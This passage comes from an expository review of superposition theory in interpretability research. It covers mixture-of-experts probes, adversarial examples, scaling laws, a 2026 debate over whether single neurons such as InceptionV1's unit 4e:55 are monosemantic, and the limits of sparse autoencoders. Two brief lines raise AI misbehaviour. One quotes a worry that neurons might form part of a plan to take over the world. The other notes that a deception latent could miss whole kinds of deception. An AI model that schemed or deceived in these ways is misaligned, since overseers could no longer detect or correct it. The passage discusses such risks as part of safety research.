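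Three years later, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models. It compared a dense network that had 100 features and 20 dimensions with mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, each a small version of the network described above. Mixtures with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Both results fit the idea that superposition is useful and that mixtures rely on it less.

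Chaudhari and colleagues describe the mixtures as more monosemantic, by which they mean that feature directions overlap less, even if each direction still involves several neurons. Superposition also remained. In one experiment with 100 models of ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition.

With two or more experts, they found smoother transitions than the sharp phase changes of the dense toy models. Elhage and colleagues had made no prediction about this, but they had taken sharp transitions as a reason for hope, because a sharp boundary implies a region with no superposition, which engineers might be able to reach. In this set of comparisons, each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense network, so the mixtures had more dimensions in total, which could explain part of the reduction in overlap.

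Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied 12 language models instead of toy models. For 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, they trained probes that could use only a small number of neurons. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. If a probe does well with a single neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. In mixture-of-experts models, single-neuron probes often did nearly as well as probes with up to 64 neurons, but in dense models they did much worse.

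Single-neuron probes did better in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, than in the dense OLMo-7B from the same family. This counts against the idea that mixtures do well only because they have more parameters. The probes also tended to do better in models that use a smaller share of their experts. They scored lower in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent. The 2022 argument implies this kind of trend, although these models also differ in size and training data.

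However, the method favours the mixtures in two ways unrelated to superposition. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best score from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of a mixture, which gave the mixtures more chances at a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. A neuron that responds to both closing brackets and French verbs will look monosemantic if the router never sends its expert any French.

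Filtering the tokens can also unbalance the examples. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept. But if 90 percent of the tokens that reach one expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present would score about 0.95 out of 1 on F1, their measure, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A fairer baseline would test the dense model's neurons on the same filtered tokens, with the same number of attempts.

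The measurements also don't directly test the theory's prediction, since a network without any overlap can still have polysemantic neurons if its feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Not all the evidence on neurons agrees, either. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has found that dense and mixture-of-experts models look alike.

Elhage and colleagues published the prediction well before either test, and results so far have matched its direction. But people who had never heard of superposition might also have guessed that neurons in specialised blocks would have narrower meanings, because specialisation is the usual reason for dividing a network into experts. The theory adds the claim that overlap falls because idle neurons come to take little compute. Someone could test that claim by training dense and mixture models on the same data and varying only the share of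 experts in use.

The same discussion also tried to explain why, as of 2022, mixture-of-experts models had not improved performance as much as their design seemed to promise. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be the reason, since dense networks were already getting a similar benefit from it. By 2026, as Herbst and colleagues note, mixture-of-experts models had become the dominant design for large language models. This shows how easily the theory could explain a fact that turned out to be temporary, though it doesn't refute superposition.

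### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example might be a photograph of a truck that a classifier labels as a car because of changes too small for a person to notice. Superposition offers a simple explanation. Suppose a hundred other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If an attacker raises each by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each change contributes only 0.005. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can choose changes that do.

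Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They added that someone defending a "superposition maximalist stance" could derive three other effects. Making a network robust should reduce its performance, because it has to give up some features. Robust networks should also be easier to interpret. An attack made for one network should often work on another, if correlations in the data lead both to arrange their features in similar ways. Other researchers had already reported all three, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that there were compelling explanations that did not involve superposition.

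In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) of the interpretability company Goodfire took up the maximalist case. In toy models, they showed that more superposition made networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced superposition. To their surprise, vulnerability dropped for a while when features settled into antipodal pairs, even though superposition had increased. They suggested that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

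Gorton and Lewis could test only one of the two causal directions in a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They trained SAEs on the activations of versions of ResNet18 that had undergone different strengths of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis inferred that these networks had less superposition, and argued that "from a Popperian perspective" the hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising.

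The prediction that adversarial training lowers an SAE's reconstruction error deserves some credit, but a rival theory also makes it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the label but are brittle, and that adversarial attacks exploit these patterns. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them, the network has fewer features to represent, and an SAE should reconstruct its activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way for robustness to lower the SAE's error except by reducing superposition. Ilyas's account could be true alongside theirs, but it explains the lower error without making superposition the cause of the network's original vulnerability.

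If the pattern of overlaps matters, an attack should transfer between networks that share a pattern but not between networks that don't. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on toy classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in linked pairs, 33 percent transferred. When all the inputs were correlated, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred. The revised hypothesis therefore made a new and correct prediction, and the result confirms, at least in toy models, the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues suggested for transfer in 2022.

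Another toy result provides little evidence about superposition. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best possible attack from the network's weights and found that a standard attack method produced almost the same attack (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). But the standard method follows the slope of the network's output, and in a linear network like theirs, that slope points along the derived direction whether or not any features overlap. A better control gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that no features had to overlap. In 1,000 attempts on that network, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

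They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlaps between the directions for different classes to predict the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that turns a truck into a car might also push the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. However, the two-dimensional version classified only 59 percent of images correctly, compared with 89 percent for the ten-dimensional one.

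Attacks still succeeded in the ten-dimensional networks, where the classes overlapped little, so overlap between classes in the last layer is not necessary for adversarial examples. Overlap between features in earlier layers might still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The stronger claim, that superposition is the main cause in ordinary networks, remains untested. Testing it would require changing superposition in a real network without changing much else.

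### Scaling laws

Larger language models make better predictions. The part of their loss that depends on model size falls roughly as a power of that size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to derive such a law from superposition.

In a toy model where some features appeared often and others rarely, training settings could change the amount of superposition without any change to the data. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights, reduced superposition. Reversing the setting, so that it pulled the length of every feature's vector towards 1, increased it.

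With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and the loss came from those it ignored. The loss then fell as a power law in width only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In m dimensions, well-packed directions overlap by about 1/√m. The loss depends on squared errors, so this part of it falls as 1/m and halves when the width doubles. This scaling held for many frequency patterns, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

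Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and found that the size-dependent part of the loss was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they calculated a power of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both powers are near the predicted value of 1, although 1 lies outside both margins of error.

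Researchers had published scaling laws for language models in 2020 and the Chinchilla results in 2022, so this was not a novel prediction in the simple sense. The case is stronger on Worrall's rule, because the value of 1 comes from the geometry of packing directions into a space, and Liu and colleagues did not adjust it to fit the language models. But they built the theory to explain scaling laws and knew roughly what those laws looked like, so the result does not count as novel on Zahar's test.

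Rival theories also predict power laws, and one predicts the same exponent. Two of the three researchers, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, co-wrote a 2024 paper that derived a loss proportional to 1/width without superposition. In that account, many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and a wider network averages over more of these parts. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs, and that language models have less capacity than they need. That is plausible, but the exponent alone is not enough to tell which account is correct.

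They offered more direct evidence from the final layer of the language models, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. However, random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained final layer would pass the same test. Some overlap is also unavoidable when a model has more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The debate about superposition is over features in the middle of a network, where there is no vocabulary list to identify the directions and researchers hope that SAEs can find them.

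The derivation also leaves out depth. Real models usually get deeper as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from limited depth falls at about the same rate as the loss from limited width. They cannot predict how the loss depends on the total number of parameters, which is the usual form of a scaling law.

Their suggestions for future models are riskier, which makes them more valuable as tests. They expect training methods that encourage superposition to let smaller models match larger ones. They also expect a different scaling pattern to become important above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add depth more than width. They cite nGPT, which keeps its weight vectors at a fixed length and trains faster, as early support for the first suggestion. But nGPT came before the suggestion, and it may train faster for other reasons. A stricter test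 would strengthen superposition in a language model while keeping its size and data the same. The model should improve if interference sets the loss, but the averaging account doesn't predict this.

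## The cat-and-car neuron: whether single neurons were misread

Superposition entered the field as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, and the best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these images have something in common and ruled out even "some subtle shared feature". On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, published an essay arguing that the images do share a feature, a V shape.

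### What excites unit 4e:55

For their 2020 claim that cats and cars share nothing, Olah and colleagues cited only feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron more active. For neuron 4e:55, it produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These images are some evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, because each adjustment raises its activation. But for their claims about curve detectors, Olah and colleagues had six further kinds of evidence, including artificial curves drawn at many angles and the weights into and out of each neuron.

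Cammarata calls his new view a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay published by Goodfire, where he works. He had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. A cat's face narrows towards a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

That grid suggested the idea, so testing it requires other images. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the images that excite it, and reports that rounded shapes suppress it. If 4e:55 were just a cat detector and a car detector sharing one unit, pool tables should not excite it and rounded shapes should not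 suppress it. However, these are selected examples, so they can't show how often V-shaped objects fail to excite the neuron.

A V shape alone also doesn't explain the whiskers and fur in the feature visualizations, which should have shown bare Vs if only the outline mattered. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (HeadTopics, 2026) says the revision clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature. The revised claim fits the old evidence better but is weaker. If the neuron needs a V together with fur or shiny metal, one could still reasonably say it has two meanings. Researchers could test this by showing the neuron plain drawn Vs and cats with round faces.

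### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", an idea he and colleagues first mentioned in a 2021 paper. As training continues, a neuron adds new responses related to the ones it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had combined two unrelated things, "iy" and "do it yourself".

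If superposition is the cause instead, the features that share a neuron don't need to have anything in common except that they rarely occur together. Many pairings would work almost equally well, so a researcher can learn very little from the particular pairing. Under recursive generalization, the pairing reflects a similarity that the researcher can look for.

A chain of resemblances can connect almost any two concepts if the investigator chooses the links after seeing both ends. Saved copies of a network from successive stages of training can help test such a chain. If Cammarata is right, they should show the middle link before the last one. He has watched neurons develop this way and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A stricter test would be to examine half-trained neurons, predict which concept each will respond to next, and compare the success rate with that of predictions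 made from different neurons.

One of Cammarata's cases comes closer to a real test, because he expected the opposite result. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. Decoding leaves an investigator much less room for interpretation than looking for a shape in a set of photographs.

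### The car detector and the dog neurons

The main evidence for superposition in *Zoom In* came from a circuit rather than from unit 4e:55. The circuit spreads a car detector's signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. A shared shape might explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, but in this circuit the network seemed to have separated cars cleanly and then mixed them with dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

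Spreading the car across dog neurons saves neurons without losing information only if a later neuron recovers the car. Suppose a car raises each of four dog neurons to 0.5, while a dog raises only one of them, to 1. A later neuron that adds the four activations and subtracts 1 gives 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. Cammarata now says that no neuron in InceptionV1 combines the activations this way. He also says that the circuit spreading the car across dog neurons is the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

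This is a more serious problem for the 2020 account than the V shape, because the account depends on this step. How serious it is depends on how thorough the search was, since a later layer could recover the car through small weights spread over many neurons, and a search could easily miss those weights.

Cammarata proposes instead that the car signal reaches those neurons through ordinary generalization and composition. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the supposed dog neurons are of this kind, a car detector is a sensible input to them, since a car and a dog can face the same way. In networks trained from new random starting points, superposition should send the car signal to a different and fairly arbitrary set of neurons each time, while Cammarata's account predicts that the receiving neurons should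 share a pose with the car detector in every network.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. He added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should mix unrelated things the most. Instead, they covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

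Here superposition and its rival predicted different results, and the rival did better, although the outcome depends on what counts as easy to interpret. The result also shows a limit of the toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied. The features in their artificial data had nothing in common, so a network without room for all of them could not represent a broader category instead, as it could with real kinds of car.

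### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The essay's most quoted numbers concern language models. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI in 2023 to explain neurons automatically, which Steven Bills and colleagues described in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations. 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

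Cammarata counted "poles" for the new audit of Qwen3-32B. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.

| Audit | Units | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | Explanation predicts activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

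In Qwen3-32B, another 7 percent or so of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 percent come from different models, units and standards, and Mowshowitz warns readers not to treat the rise as a like-for-like improvement. Counting each pole separately raises the newer figure. A neuron that goes positive for cats and negative for cars can be counted as one neuron with two meanings or as two poles with one meaning each. The standards differ even more. The 2023 score could be low because the neuron had several meanings, or because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation or guessed badly from a good one. The new audits test only whether a neuron has one main meaning, and allow minor related meanings.

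Both audits examined GPT-2 XL, so a difference between models can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about 4 percentage points, so most of the rise must come from better tools or an easier standard. The audits don't show how much comes from each.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, saying that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

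Cammarata had partly anticipated the complaint about looseness. In a note to the essay, he writes that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers "one thing". Counting weak activations brings in more related material, since a neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he doesn't think much depends on it. He cares more about why things share a neuron, and he thinks a neuron's two or three meanings occur together because the network treats them as similar.

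That last reply is the weakest, because it could explain away any result. If sharing a neuron is evidence that two things are similar to the network, no pair of meanings could count as unrelated. As a control, researchers could make false pairs by taking one response from each of two different neurons, mix them with real pairs, and ask judges who don't know which is which to find a common theme in each. If the judges also find a theme in most of the false pairs, a figure of 90 percent is weak evidence that the meanings in the real pairs are related.

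There is also some evidence that a single description of a neuron misses a lot. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that splits a neuron's activations into several groups and explains each separately. In three open language models, its explanations matched the real activations better than those from single-pass methods. The system also revises its explanations repeatedly, which may account for part of the gain, and the groups might still be related to one another. Even so, the result makes the 90 percent figure harder to take at face value.

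### The companion paper

Goodfire's more technical account, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. One of its five authors, Owen Lewis, had argued the year before that superposition causes adversarial examples. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and makes a more modest claim than the essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept. They therefore focus on what a neuron does in the circuits it belongs to, and treat the similarity of the texts that excite it as secondary. They found that most neurons have a single role in these circuits, or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others.

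Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions predict a neuron's behavior, which the essay's percentages do not measure. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it. Using only that description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "Colorado" rules out nearly all random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which worsened the predictions of the model containing it, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that the second model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

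These are new predictions about inputs and interventions, which a good repair to a theory should make. But not all of them test whether a neuron has one meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would still fire strongly for a text about an ideal cat.

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the model's experts to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined this result in 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so following a single prediction in full would mean reading about twenty times as many neurons.

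The choice of model also mattered. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from about 8 to about 18 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked Goodfire's model for this effect or published a planned test of the 90 percent figure.

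### Neurons as a basis for circuits

A different group had begun to make the case for studying neurons before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many units are needed to account for a model's behaviour on a task. A circuit is sparse if a few units are enough, which gives a person less to read. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output, kept the neurons that contributed most, and found that these gave circuits as sparse as SAE latents do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

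This matters because neurons are the natural baseline for SAEs. They are already part of the model, so they need no training and involve no reconstruction error. If neurons do as well, there must be some other reason to use an SAE. But the result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a model might use only a hundred neurons for one sentence even if each of them does something unrelated in another.

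Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined meaning more directly, through what a neuron adds to the model's output. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

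### What follows if Cammarata is right

The "John" neuron shows how much the idea of a neuron having one meaning has changed. It is polysemantic by the definition in *Zoom In*, which concerned inputs, because it responds to both software and scripture, but judged by its output it does one thing. Changing a definition after an awkward result invites suspicion, but this change has some merit because descriptions of what neurons do now support predictions that can fail. The essay's own percentages deserve less credit, because a sympathetic judge can nearly always find a common theme.

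If the rereading holds up, the failure belongs to the protective belt, and the core claim that networks contain understandable units would be better supported than its defenders had thought. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the typical neuron is understandable. But the history also counts against the field's methods. The same researcher looked at the same images six years apart and reached opposite conclusions, and for most of that time his colleagues built on the first conclusion without repeating the test.

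Even a correct label for every neuron would leave much of the safety problem unsolved. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata expects the work to get easier, as with a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean. He says it is highly speculative to hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

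Even if all of a network's neurons had a single meaning, it could still have plenty of superposition in its residual stream. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes Nanda's observation that superposition in neurons implies polysemantic neurons. A network with only single-meaning neurons would therefore have no superposition in its neurons, whereas the loss of 4e:55 as an example removes only one piece of evidence for superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If 70 percent of those neurons each have a distinct meaning, there are about 4,500 meanings, whose directions cannot all be perpendicular. Researchers who want to read the residual stream would still have to separate overlapping features, which is what SAEs are supposed to do.

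## Sparse dictionaries: whether they recover a network's own features

If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, an SAE trained on enough activations should recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that dictionary learning would return an idealised set of features if the dictionary had no size limit. Smaller dictionaries would give a coarser version of that set, and larger ones would converge on it. The group also expected SAEs trained on different networks to find matching latents, because a feature that helps one network represent its data probably helps another.

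A latent can be interpretable and useful without being one of the network's own units, meaning a part that the network itself relies on. It is interpretable if a person can describe when it is active, and useful if it helps someone find, predict or change something. The lettered squares on a street map are also easy to describe and help people find an address, but they aren't parts of the city. Showing that latents are interpretable or useful therefore doesn't establish this conjecture.

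### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. When they removed the latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one whose activations were most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

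They chose that latent partly because it was easy to test, so they also tested a wider sample. They gave a language model descriptions of latents and neurons and had it predict which next tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent. This was independent evidence, since SAE training does not use a latent's effect on the output.

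To test universality, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and gave it its own dictionary. The typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its counterpart in the second transformer, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. The conjecture passed this test against a sensible baseline. However, the two transformers had the same design and training data, and the team called this "the most minimal version of universality".

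### Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They produced interpretable latents, although many critics had doubted that SAEs would work on a model of this size.

A latent for errors in computer code is among the most convincing examples. It was active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. They had labelled the latent from the texts that activate it, so its effects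 on the model's output were a separate test of the label. For 82 percent of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE was not just reproducing individual neurons.

The dictionary's size overstates the number of features found. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live latents. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, the list was about 1 percent complete, rather than the 3 percent given by counting every latent.

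The labels also fit strong activations much better than weak ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues answer that weak activations have less effect on the model and often involve related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure the opposite failure, in which a latent is inactive even though its concept is present.

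### What the reconstructions leave out

If a dictionary contained all of a layer's features, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction would not hurt the model's performance. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that the replacement raised the loss 21 percent as much as setting the whole layer's activations to zero. With 131,072 latents instead of 4,096, the figure fell to 5.5 percent. Zeroing a layer is a drastic comparison, though. They also expected each further gain to need more latents than the last. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

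The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct seems to matter more than its size suggests. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size and found that the SAE errors changed a model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found a factor of about three in OpenLLaMA-3B. Random errors may be too easy a comparison, because activations hardly vary in most random directions and the network may ignore those directions. A fairer control would draw the errors from the directions in which activations usually vary.

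Claflin proposes that networks also store how concepts combine, which a sum of separate features cannot express, and adds to the SAE a component that multiplies latents together. The enlarged model reduced the excess disturbance by 52 percent, but the new linear part alone reduced it by 51 percent, so the result gives little support to Claflin's proposal.

### Feature splitting

As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, single latents split into groups of narrower ones. With 512 latents, one covered all Base64 text. With 4,096, there were three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for Base64.

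Some splits therefore reveal distinctions nobody was looking for. But one large dictionary had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. The network may have a separate feature for each context. Or it may combine a feature for "the" with one for mathematics, and the sparsity penalty may favour a single latent for the pair.

Feature splitting fits the conjecture if it eventually stops. Bricken and colleagues also considered that it might never stop, because some features might be continuous families with no definite number of members. That is reasonable, but neither outcome can confirm a theory that allows both. Testing the theory requires a prediction of which latents will survive as the dictionary grows.

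### Absorption

In splitting, a broad latent becomes several narrow ones. In absorption, the broad latent stays but develops gaps. The loss function explains why.

Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with s" and a perpendicular one for "snake". In these coordinates, "sun" is (1, 0) and "snake" is (1, 1), because "snake" also starts with s. The table shows two dictionaries that both rebuild the two words exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them.

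| Word | Activations with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Penalty | Activations with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1 and 0 | λ | 1 and 0 | λ |
| snake | 1 and 1 | 2λ | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The dictionary on the left matches the network, but the one on the right has a lower loss. In the right-hand dictionary, the "snake" latent also encodes that the word starts with s. A researcher will label the other latent "starts with s", which is correct for nearly every word, and will not expect it to be inactive on "snake". Training an SAE with a fixed number of active latents similarly favors the right-hand dictionary, because "snake" then uses one of those latents instead of two.

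David Chanin and colleagues identified absorption in 2024 by studying how SAEs represent the first letters of words. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a later example, from SAEs of nine sizes trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the initial letter "a" activated on 96 percent of the inputs beginning with "ab", 88 percent of those with "ap" and 99 percent of those with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent activated on only 24, 34 and 39 percent, and three new latents covered most of the rest. The new direction for "ab" was a mixture of a specific "ab" direction and the general "a" direction, as the arithmetic predicts.

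Absorption is a serious problem for safety because a latent for deception could pass every check on the texts that activate it and still fail to activate on an entire kind of deception.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

An SAE begins training with random weights, which shouldn't matter much if it recovers the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different random weights, using the same data in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They matched the latents one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

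Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 percent for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so each SAE had missed some things that another had found.

This result seems to conflict with the agreement between dictionaries in the one-layer model, but the SAEs differed in ways that affect overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, and in SAEs with the older sparsity penalty that Bricken and colleagues used. Agreement is not enough to show that a dictionary is correct. Every run could produce the same wrong dictionary, because the absorbing dictionary in the table has the lower loss whatever the starting point.

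The evidence so far is against the idea that SAEs differ because the network has far more features than any of these dictionaries can hold and each SAE finds a different sample of them. If that were so, the share of latents unique to one SAE should fall towards zero as researchers train more SAEs. With nine, it was still about 35 percent, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, though nine runs are too few to show where it ends. The trend with size is also the reverse of what this idea predicts, since a larger dictionary shares a smaller fraction of its latents with its twin.

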